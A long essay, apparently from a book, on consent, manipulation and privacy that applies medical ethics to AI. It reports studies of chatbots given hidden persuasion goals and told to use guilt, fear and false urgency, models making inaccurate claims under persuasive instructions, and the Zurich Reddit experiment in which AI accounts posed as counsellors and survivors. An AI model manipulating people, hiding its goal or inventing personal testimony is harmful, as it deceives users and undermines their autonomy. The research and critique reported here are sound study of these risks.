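Manipulation does not require false beliefs. DeGrazia and Millum use the term "motivational manipulation" for intentionally getting someone to act on a desire that they would not, on reflection, consider a good enough reason. They imagine a patient who wants to change doctors and asks his current doctor to transfer his records. The doctor sighs, looks him in the eye and says she feels really bad that he is leaving. He feels guilty and stays with her.

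Rational persuasion is influence through the honest use of reasons. Suppose a man is considering surgery for back pain. His doctor explains the evidence for surgery and for physical therapy, and reminds him that his pain tends to come and go. He decides against surgery, as she thinks he should. She may have influenced him as much as the other doctor influenced her patient, but she left him better able to decide by his own standards.

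Deception about an important fact makes consent invalid, but consent obtained through manipulation may still be valid. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of a man with a treatable cancer who refuses chemotherapy because of the nausea and hair loss. His doctors have explained everything and recommended the treatment. They learn from his family that he is fond of a younger doctor who reminds him of the daughter he never had, so they send her to see him. She listens to his stories, laughs at his jokes and asks why he is putting off treatment. He agrees to the chemotherapy because he wants to please her.

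DeGrazia and Millum think his consent is valid because he has all the information and can still say no. If she had lied about the side effects, he would not have known what he was agreeing to, and if she had threatened him, he could not have safely refused. They still regard the manipulation as a pro tanto wrong because it made his decision-making worse by his own standards. It could be justified if the treatment would help him enough and the doctors had no better way to win his agreement.

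This seems right for mild manipulation, but manipulated consent is not always valid. The back patient whose surgeon pressed her into an operation had also heard about her alternatives, yet she was psychologically unable to refuse. If the younger doctor's charm had affected the cancer patient that strongly, his agreement would not have been a real authorisation either.

DeGrazia and Millum do not want doctors to manipulate patients routinely. Patients often know their own interests better than doctors do, and some doctors favour more aggressive treatment than the patient needs. Frequent manipulation would also damage trust in medicine.

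### Nudges and framing

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge", define it as any feature of the setting of a choice that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a government might register everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, or a hospital might attach patients' photographs to their X-rays so that radiologists read the X-rays more carefully. The photographs seem harmless because they encourage radiologists to do what they already have good reason to do.

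Framing is harder to judge. In an experiment that DeGrazia and Millum describe, patients in a clinic waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure that widens a narrowed artery. Both explained the possible complications, but one ended by saying that 99 percent of patients have none, and the other ended by saying that complications occur in one out of a hundred people. The patients then said whether they would have the procedure if their doctor advised it. When its purpose was only to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who saw the "99 percent" video said yes.

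Nobody deceived these patients, since both endings state the same fact. DeGrazia and Millum call framing manipulative insofar as it leads people to give a risk too much or too little weight. The experiment shows that at least one of the videos had this effect on some patients, but it doesn't show which one. Perhaps "99 percent" made people complacent or "one in a hundred" scared them.

A doctor has to word the risk somehow, and the obvious solution is to use both frames. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a set of guidelines based on a study of how people understand risk figures, recommends giving the number of people expected to die, such as 2 in 1,000, and adding once that the other 998 would survive.

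### Testing a chatbot for manipulation

A chatbot cannot use physical force, and it usually controls little that it could threaten to take away. It therefore influences people mostly by changing how they see their options, and depending on its instructions it can deceive, manipulate, nudge or persuade them. As DeGrazia and Millum define them, deception and manipulation also require an intention. Whether software can have intentions is disputed, but the dispute matters little when a person has told the chatbot what to make people believe.

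In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a language model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. Unlike DeGrazia and Millum, they count deception as a form of manipulation.

The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two fictitious food supplements. They rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. About a third learned from one-sided information cards. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their views in a particular direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative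 tactics in half of these chats. In the other half they gave it the same goal without suggesting manipulative tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

Participants could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers also used another language model to search the public policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, and a false sense of urgency.

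The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when the researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they did not. The extra tactics often made no difference to the outcome:

- **Public policy:** Both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did and got more people to sign petitions. There was no significant difference between the two versions.
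- **Finance:** Both versions beat the cards at changing people's minds and getting them to invest their bonus. The manipulative version was better only at strengthening views that people already held.
- **Health:** The manipulative version changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

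Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to another. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people whose chats included them were less likely to move in the model's direction, while people whose chats maligned other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear more often with people who were already resisting.

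Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of a manipulative process from the harm of its outcome. This fits the idea of a pro tanto wrong, since a doctor who tries to make a patient feel guilty is disrespectful even if the patient leaves anyway. However, the count of tactics probably misses some disrespect, because hiding a goal is not one of the eight tactics. In the finance and health experiments, participants thought they were trying out a new investment or health platform, so they could reasonably expect balanced help, but even the version told not to deceive them hid its goal.

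### Changing voters' minds

Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments on political persuasion by chatbots in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to be respectful and to rely on facts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

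The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes the larger shift as about four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

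Much of the model's persuasiveness seems to have come from facts, since it became far less persuasive when Lin's team prevented it from using them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found the same in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Models that were simply told to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points when the instructions emphasised facts and evidence. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

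*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the chatbots still moved people 4.6 points further. The chatbots wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Chatbots also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, by an average of about 15 pence.

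These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The chatbots' advantage in fundraising had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people a new chance to donate.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an AI assistant for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. This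 continued for eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary between people. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

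The effect was small partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform. But people whose earlier conversations offered more chances saw more of these arguments and were no more persuaded, so a passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. A company could tell its assistant to argue harder, but people might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

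### Many claims, some of them false

On DeGrazia and Millum's account, a chatbot that gives voters honest and relevant facts about a candidate's policies respects their autonomy and may even help them decide. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, however, only 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, and the most persuasive settings produced the least accurate information. One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when the researchers told it to focus on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate.

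Lying does not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to result from demanding so many claims. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* study and the 2025 experiments, suspects that models run out of accurate information and start making things up.

If so, the model may be more like the doctor who honestly believed that a blood pressure drug had no sexual side effects than like a doctor who lies. This doesn't excuse a campaign that keeps using instructions it knows will produce many false claims. And under the three conditions, a voter who changes their vote because of an important false belief has not chosen autonomously, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

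Accurate claims can also mislead if they leave out the other side. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, that people can follow the better argument only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. Whether a one-sided case is deceptive depends on what the listener expects. A patient expects a surgeon to mention the serious risks, but nobody expects a defence lawyer to present the prosecution's case. Lin's participants knew they were talking to an advocate. The people whose assistant secretly argued about basic income had no such warning about that topic, and would normally expect an assistant to give its best answer.

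The secret persuasion was therefore more disrespectful of people's autonomy than the open conversation, although it changed their views only about a tenth as much. The amount someone's views change is a poor measure of how much a persuader has disrespected their autonomy.

In their contest between chatbots and people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. They offer several possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would be ordinary persuasion, at least when the claims are true. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A long list of reasons is some evidence for a position when a person had to work to find them, but much weaker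 evidence when a chatbot can produce an equally long list for the other side in seconds. Someone who relies on the length of a chatbot's list is making a mistake similar to the one in the angioplasty experiment. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Telling a changed mind from a manipulated one

A person who used to oppose a policy and now supports it may have learned something, or somebody may have exploited their fears. Their survey answers would be the same in either case, so an experiment that measures only changes in belief can't distinguish the two. Akbulut and colleagues therefore counted manipulative tactics separately.

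Counting tactics can also mislead evaluators, because the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and honest in another. A surgeon who says "you will die without this operation" is frightening the patient, but the patient needs to know about the danger. To tell an honest warning from a scare tactic, an evaluator has to know whether the danger is real and how much it matters to the decision.

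DeGrazia and Millum's definition of manipulation suggests another test, which is whether people would still think they had good reason for their choice once they understood how someone had influenced them. The man with back pain could learn everything about his doctor's methods and still stand by his decision, but the man who stayed with his doctor out of guilt might well change his mind. Approving of the result is not enough to pass this test, because the cancer patient might be glad that he had chemotherapy and still think that pleasing a young doctor was a silly reason to start it.

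Experiments can come close to this test by telling people beforehand what a chatbot might do. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may give biased or selective information. The warning helped protect them from being persuaded, so part of the usual effect seems to depend on people not thinking of this possibility. That is a good reason to warn them, but it does not show that the effect was manipulation, because a warned listener may dismiss sound arguments along with bad ones.

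General warnings also do not tell people which claims are false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Even careful listeners could not have checked dozens of claims in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so they depended on the speaker for the facts, as patients depend on doctors.

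Even full knowledge may not protect people from influence that works through their feelings. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people may be unable to resist a robot's smile or attentive gaze even when they know that it is only a design feature. They mention a robot that got people to reveal intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Their argument is mainly about physical robots, which they think provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen.

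How long a change lasts is not a reliable test either. Effects that persist for months make it less likely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a change based on good reasons can fade as people forget them, and people can believe a skilful lie for the rest of their lives.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran more than thirty AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post. Another model picked the most promising one, and an account posted it after a random delay to look natural. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their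 earlier posts. The researchers had told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

None of the users knew they were arguing with software or taking part in research. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

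Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed the accounts' 1,532 comments and found that the account claimed a personal identity or experience in 43 percent of them. The identities they looked for included lawyer, trauma counsellor, immigrant and survivor. One account said that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. They also found that 46 percent of comments "targeted" an identity, but this figure includes comments that merely mention a group such as teenagers, so it does not measure how often the accounts used what the models had guessed about a user.

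The experiment may be defensible where a comment only gave reasons, on the grounds that people go to this forum to have their views challenged and a good argument is good whoever makes it. This defence does not cover personal testimony, which carries weight because somebody lived through what they describe. A user who changed their mind because a trauma counsellor disagreed with them was relying on a counsellor who did not exist. In DeGrazia and Millum's terms this is plain deception, and it would be wrong even if the comment's conclusion were true.

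The researchers also wronged users by experimenting on them without their consent, which would have been wrong even if every comment had been honest and clearly labelled. The users had invited arguments from other forum members, but had not given anyone permission to study how easily software could change their minds.

DeGrazia and Millum accept that people can validly consent to being deceived, for instance by joining a study after hearing that the researchers will hide some of its details. Similarly, Velez and colleagues' participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not that the assistant would argue with them about basic income. Asking Reddit users beforehand might have made them suspicious and spoiled the results, but the Zurich team could have recruited volunteers for a private forum on similar terms. Those volunteers might have been more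 guarded than ordinary Reddit users. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own experiment, and researchers normally accept it when they ask for consent.

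## Control over personal information and data

Before arguing with some of the Reddit users, the Zurich researchers had a language model guess personal details about them from their earlier posts. The posts were public, so the researchers revealed no secrets. Users could still object that they had written the posts for other people on a forum, and that it was up to them whether anyone turned the posts into a profile.

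The idea that people should control their personal information extends respect for autonomy from their bodies to facts about them. It is usually called informational self-determination, meaning a person's authority to decide how others disclose and use information about them.

### From the body to the file

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, worried by photography and mass-circulation newspapers, argued for a legal "right to be let alone". As Pistilli and Trevelin recount in their chapter *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Warren and Brandeis thought that people lost this right over facts they had published or had allowed others to publish. Consent waived a protection, much as it does in surgery.

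Computers gave people a new fear, because an office that held one harmless fact about someone could now combine it with facts from many other offices. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent information about them is communicated to others". By this definition, people who choose to tell a friend about an illness keep their privacy, but they lose it if the friend tells their employer without their permission.

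The best-known legal version of the idea came from West Germany. The government planned a compulsory census for the spring of 1983. Officials could also use the answers to correct local population registers and pass some of them to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court halted the census in April and gave its judgment on 15 December. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them are not free to plan their lives. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a political meeting, for example, may stay at home. The judges derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. This right allows people, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their own data.

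The judges struck down the transfer of census data to other authorities and its comparison with local registers, and they demanded better safeguards, but people still had to answer the census when it finally took place in 1987. The new right required a law that stated the purpose of the collection, a sufficient public interest, and officials who kept to that purpose. The judges also denied that people have absolute control over "their" data. They wrote that information about a person is also a picture of social life, so it does not belong to that person alone.

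Consent has a larger role in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". People must give it by a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A company that uses personal data for several purposes needs consent for each one, and people may withdraw their consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

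But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. An employer legally required to report wages to the tax office doesn't need the employee's permission. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. AI companies have often relied on this ground.

### Secrecy, control and context

Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a period of depression. The patient has given up some privacy if privacy means secrecy, but none if it means control, as long as nobody else learns of the depression without the patient's agreement.

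The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a different account of privacy, called contextual integrity. A flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was originally shared. To judge a flow, Nissenbaum asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A doctor who describes a patient's depression to a psychiatrist treating the same patient is probably acting within medical norms, but describing it to the patient's employer violates them.

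The control view and Nissenbaum's view disagree if the patient signed a form that allowed the doctor to inform employers. On the control view, a valid signature makes the disclosure acceptable. On Nissenbaum's view, consent is one of the terms on which information may be shared, and there could be good reasons in medicine not to let employers ask for it. For example, patients who expect such a form may stop telling their doctors the truth.

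Contextual integrity explains why a doctor need not ask permission before every conversation with a colleague about a patient, and why Reddit users can object to profiling based on their public posts. It is less helpful where norms are bad or do not exist yet. Under Nissenbaum's theory, people can criticise bad norms by asking whether they serve the purpose of the setting. The theory is harder to apply to chatbots, because one person uses them like a search engine, another like a diary and a third like a therapist.

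### Whose information is it?

The argument for asking people before using their data closely follows the argument for asking before surgery:

1. People have the authority to decide how others use information about them.
2. A company that uses the information without permission takes that decision away from them.
3. Agreement gives permission only if people understand the central facts and could have refused.
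4. Therefore, unless there is a weightier reason not to, companies must obtain informed and voluntary consent before they use people's data.

People have a weaker claim to control information about themselves than to control their bodies. A surgeon who operates on a patient cuts into something that belongs only to the patient. But if a neighbour looks out of the window and sees someone come home drunk, few people would say the neighbour needs permission to remember it.

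More than one person may have an interest in the same fact. Kamocki and Witt (2024), in *Ethical Issues in Language Resources and Language Technology*, imagine that Team A loses a competition to Team B. Team A's members would like the result removed from a dataset because it makes them look less competent, but removing it would deprive Team B of its win. Kamocki and Witt think that people should usually be able to withdraw sensitive data about themselves, but not in this case.

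Data about one person can reveal things about others who were never asked for permission. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz app that also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the political consultancy may have received data on up to 87 million people. Even without careless software, genetic data can expose others because relatives share DNA. In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied a database of 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60 percent of searches for an American of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Police have identified suspects through such matches.

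Someone who refuses a DNA test can't stop a cousin from taking one, and the cousin's results can reveal information about them both. Requiring every relative's consent would let any one of them stop the others from learning about their own bodies. It would be better to limit what police, insurers and testing companies may do with a match, whoever agreed to the test.

Not every use of personal data clearly takes an important decision away from somebody. A transport agency that counts phones on a road to plan a bus route makes no difference to any particular driver. Someone who believes in personal sovereignty can say that the driver should have had a choice, just as David Archard's victim should have had one about the harmless swab. But on DeGrazia and Millum's scale, a less serious violation needs less justification. Planning a bus route may justify counting phones, but it would not justify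 recording where each named driver spends the night.

### Agreeing without reading

Most companies that ask for consent online do it through a privacy policy. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor calculated how long it would take to read these policies. A typical policy took about ten minutes, and they estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites in a year. Reading each site's policy once would have taken 244 hours, or about six working weeks.

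Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read the policies they agree to by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters took a shortcut that skipped the privacy policy. The policy would have taken around half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and about 98 percent of the participants did not mention this clause when the researchers asked about their concerns.

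Dougherty argues that a doctor can sometimes rely on the consent of a patient who chose not to listen, because the patient had a fair chance to learn. A company can't easily use this defence. A patient has one operation to think about and can ask questions, while an internet user would need six weeks a year to read privacy policies and a lawyer to understand them. Pistilli and Trevelin add that companies often change their policies and make few binding promises in them, so even a careful reader may not know what they have agreed to.

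Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, calls the practice of leaving privacy to individual choices "privacy self-management". He thinks it would fail even if everyone read every privacy policy, because harm often comes from combining pieces of data that are harmless on their own. The standard example is the retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. According to a well-known story, a father complained that the company was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant.

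The daughter knew that Target could see what she bought. She did not know that her purchases revealed her pregnancy, and she could not have learned this from a list of the data Target collected, because Target inferred the pregnancy from that data. She therefore lacked the understanding that consent requires, since the fact she was missing was probably the only one she would have cared about.

### Agree or leave

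Consent must also be voluntary. In February 2019 the German competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring users to let it collect data about them from its other services and from outside websites. The authority argued that a company with real competitors could not have imposed such terms. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which held in July 2023 that a company's dominance does not automatically make consent invalid but weighs against its validity. It added that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service, although the company may, if necessary, charge a fee for a version without those uses.

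Whether "agree or leave" is coercion depends on the moral baseline discussed earlier. Facebook threatens its users only if they are entitled to the service without the tracking. Otherwise it is making an offer, and the better complaint is exploitation, since the company can demand more data than it would get in a fair bargain. That complaint seems right for a network that all of someone's friends use, but weaker for a recipe site with many competitors.

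When people have neither understood how a company will use their data nor been free to refuse, the company lacks their permission. The use may still be justified on other grounds, but the company can't justify it just by pointing out that they clicked "agree". Solove sees a dilemma here, because consent protects people badly, yet a law that forbids uses they agree to looks paternalistic.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks. A law that limits how insurers may use DNA data is not only for the customer's own good, because it also protects the customer's cousin. And a rule against relying on terms that nobody has read does not override anyone's decision, because nobody decided to accept those terms. Dougherty's medic, who could not get valid consent from the refugee, had to act in the refugee's best interests. The law professor Jack Balkin has similarly proposed treating companies that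 hold sensitive data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. This would protect people who never open a privacy policy, while leaving them free to make real choices where they want to.

### A separate principle for privacy

In *Case Study*, Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) apply respect for autonomy to language-processing software. They suggest that the principle only partly covers privacy and that it would be more productive to judge privacy questions by a right to privacy. They do not develop the point, but there are good reasons for it.

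Privacy and autonomy are distinct values, and a person can lose privacy without losing autonomy. A newborn baby cannot decide anything, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to decide who sees a photograph of them in the bath. A nurse who posts the photograph online still wrongs them, but the wrong has little to do with autonomy. People who broadcast their whole lives on the internet give up much of their privacy by exercising their autonomy.

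Autonomy also cannot determine which information people should control. A landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom does something much worse than a passer-by who notices the tenant in the street, even if the tenant never learns of either and neither affects the tenant's plans. To explain the difference, one has to explain what is special about a bedroom. Personal integrity provided this kind of explanation for unwanted medical examinations.

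A right to privacy can't replace autonomy. Adults can let a partner into the bedroom or publish their own medical history, and an account of privacy that denied them these choices would be paternalistic. Privacy seems to be needed to define a person's private domain, and autonomy to determine who may give others access to it. Data protection law already works roughly this way. People can waive some of its rules, but companies must follow others, such as the duty to keep data secure, regardless of what anyone has agreed to.

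### Text from the web

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from public websites, usually without the writers' knowledge or agreement. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that implicit consent, such as a developer might infer from the fact that someone posted in public, can undermine autonomy when people have not been told what will happen and would not reasonably expect it. Someone who described a miscarriage on a support forum in 2009 could expect other people, and perhaps search engines, to read the post, but could not have expected a developer to train a chatbot on it.

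People cannot agree to a use of their data that they have not heard about, and even those who know about the use cannot foresee what a model will produce from the data. An actor might record a voice for audiobooks and later hear the same voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the scope problem and conclude that it makes informed consent impossible.

This goes too far, because consent has never required people to foresee every result. An author who publishes a novel does not know who will quote it or for what purpose. The actor can understand the central fact, that the model will be able to say anything in that voice, and can then refuse, charge more or insist on a contract that limits the model to audiobooks. The actor would not learn this from a form that mentions only "improving our services." Pistilli and Trevelin mention users of voice assistants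 who agreed to recordings for much that purpose and learned years later that human contractors were listening to them. Nothing about AI prevented the companies from telling these users about the contractors.

Scale is the more serious difficulty, because a developer can negotiate with one actor but not with everyone who has ever posted on a forum. Website owners can ask automated collectors to stay away with a file called robots.txt, but Pistilli and Trevelin point out that the file is not legally binding. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues checked about 14,000 web domains to see how many owners were refusing. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5 percent of the text in C4, a large collection of web text that many developers have used for training, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Counting restrictions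 in terms of service, the figure was 45 percent of the whole collection. A site's robots.txt file and its terms of service often contradicted each other.

Many site owners object, judging by these numbers, but they usually did not write the text on their sites. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to let Google train on its users' posts, reportedly for about $60 million a year. Users who would have refused had no say, and neither do users who would happily contribute to a model but post on a site that blocks collection. Permission from the site may settle the question of property, but not whether the writers' self-determination was respected.

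### Opting in and opting out

Unlike with old forum posts, a company that collects chats with a language model knows who its users are and can ask them for consent. Kamocki and Witt hold that if users can type whatever they like, the company should train on their input only if they opt in, and should let them change their minds later. Where the input is very useful and not sensitive, they would allow its use unless users opt out. For example, researchers could by default reuse the search history of a collection of seventeenth-century plays.

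Several large companies have done the reverse with much more sensitive material. OpenAI has trained on ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opted out. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a similar rule for consumers, whose chats it had generally not used for training before. Existing users had to choose whether to allow training before they could continue using the service, but the switch on the form was already set to "on". If they left it on, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

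Defaults matter a great deal for control over personal data. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. They estimated that fewer than one in a thousand people would agree to tracking by other companies if they had to tick the boxes themselves. As a defender of opting out could point out, most of the others probably did not refuse either; they just wanted the notice to go away. But people who do nothing should keep the protection they already had, as with the patient who refuses an operation by mistake.

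Under EU law, failing to object does not count as consent, so a company that wants an opt-out system has to rely on a different legal ground. In May 2025, Meta began training AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU, claiming a legitimate interest and providing an objection form. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused in a preliminary ruling, finding that Meta's interest outweighed that of the users. The ruling may be legally correct, but it allowed Meta to proceed without consent, so it would be misleading to describe those users as having agreed.

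### Taking data back out of a model

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that this right has little effect once a company has trained a model on a person's data, and they call this the temporality problem. It has three parts. The data continues to influence the model after the person has withdrawn consent. Developers then train the model further, so its uses move away from anything the person had in mind. Other developers may also train new models on its output, which spreads the data's influence to systems the person has never heard of.

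A language model can retain personal data from its training text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training text word for word. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Having the original page deleted does not remove such a passage from the model.

Withdrawal could mean several things in practice:

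| What the company does | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the data out of future training | Protects the person from later models | Existing models and stored copies |
| Deletes its stored copy | Nobody can read or sell the record | Whatever models have learned from it |
| Blocks certain outputs | Users no longer see the person's details | The details may still be in the model |
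| Retrains without the data | Removes its direct influence on that model | Copies and text that the old model produced |
| Destroys the model | Ends all use of that model | Copies that other people hold |

Retraining a large model for every request would be extremely expensive. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021. A developer divides the data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their answers. If someone withdraws, only the model trained on the part containing that person's data needs retraining. The developer also saves copies during training, so retraining can start from the last copy made before that data was used. This reduces the work to a twentieth or less, but twenty small models may perform worse than one large one, and developers do not usually build large language models this way. The French data protection authority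 has recommended that developers retrain periodically so they can handle such requests together. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is proportionate, especially for open models without commercial backing.

The contrast Pistilli and Trevelin draw between AI and a medical procedure with a clear beginning and end is less sharp than they suggest. A patient can withdraw consent before a surgeon removes a kidney but not afterwards, and someone who leaves a drug trial can't have their results taken out of a published paper. Consent to something irreversible can be valid if people know that it is irreversible. A company should therefore tell users, before they agree, that it can delete their chats but perhaps not what a model has learned from them. If it offers a "withdraw" button without saying this, it is misleading them about a central fact.

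Another approach is to make withdrawal matter less. Under differential privacy, which Apple uses for some of its statistics, a developer adds enough random noise that the result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of a number called epsilon, so if epsilon is 0.1, the change is at most about 10.5 percent. A model trained this way with a low epsilon is very unlikely to reproduce a phone number that appeared in one person's messages.

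Differential privacy does not prevent harm from general conclusions. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge all smokers more, and a smoker cannot avoid the increase by withholding consent to take part in the study.

### The autonomy trap

The smokers' situation helps in assessing Pistilli and Trevelin's third problem, the autonomy trap. They argue that people who consent to the use of their data may be using their autonomy to reduce it, and describe three ways this happens. A social network builds a picture of someone from their data, which then affects what they see and how others see them. A lender uses financial histories to predict who will repay, and turns people down on that basis. A model that has learned someone's voice or style can produce things they would never say.

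A choice can close off later options without being defective. People who marry, have children or take out a thirty-year mortgage give up much of their future freedom, yet these choices are among the clearest examples of running one's own life. The trap must therefore depend on something other than lost options, and Pistilli and Trevelin's best answer is that people cannot appreciate what they are giving up when they agree.

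Requiring consent works well for imitations of an actor's voice, because the imitation depends on the actor's recording, and an actor who knew this could refuse. It works less well for loan decisions, because a lender can train its model on other people's histories and then apply it to any applicant. An applicant who kept their own history out of the training data would change almost nothing, and one who refused to show it to the lender might not get a loan. A rule about which predictions a lender may use, together with a way to challenge wrong ones, would help.

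Pistilli and Trevelin draw on Catherine Flick, who followed Manson and O'Neill in treating consent to technology as a waiver of normal expectations rather than an exercise of autonomy. On this view, society would first decide what companies may ordinarily do with data, and companies would need people's consent only to do something else. People would then face few requests and might read them. As Pugh replied to Manson and O'Neill, autonomy still has a role when consent is a waiver.

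### The sale of Character.AI's chats

These questions all arose in the autumn of 2026, when Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, put its users' conversations up for sale. Its users talk to fictional characters, including some that present themselves as therapists and physicians. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, the service had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

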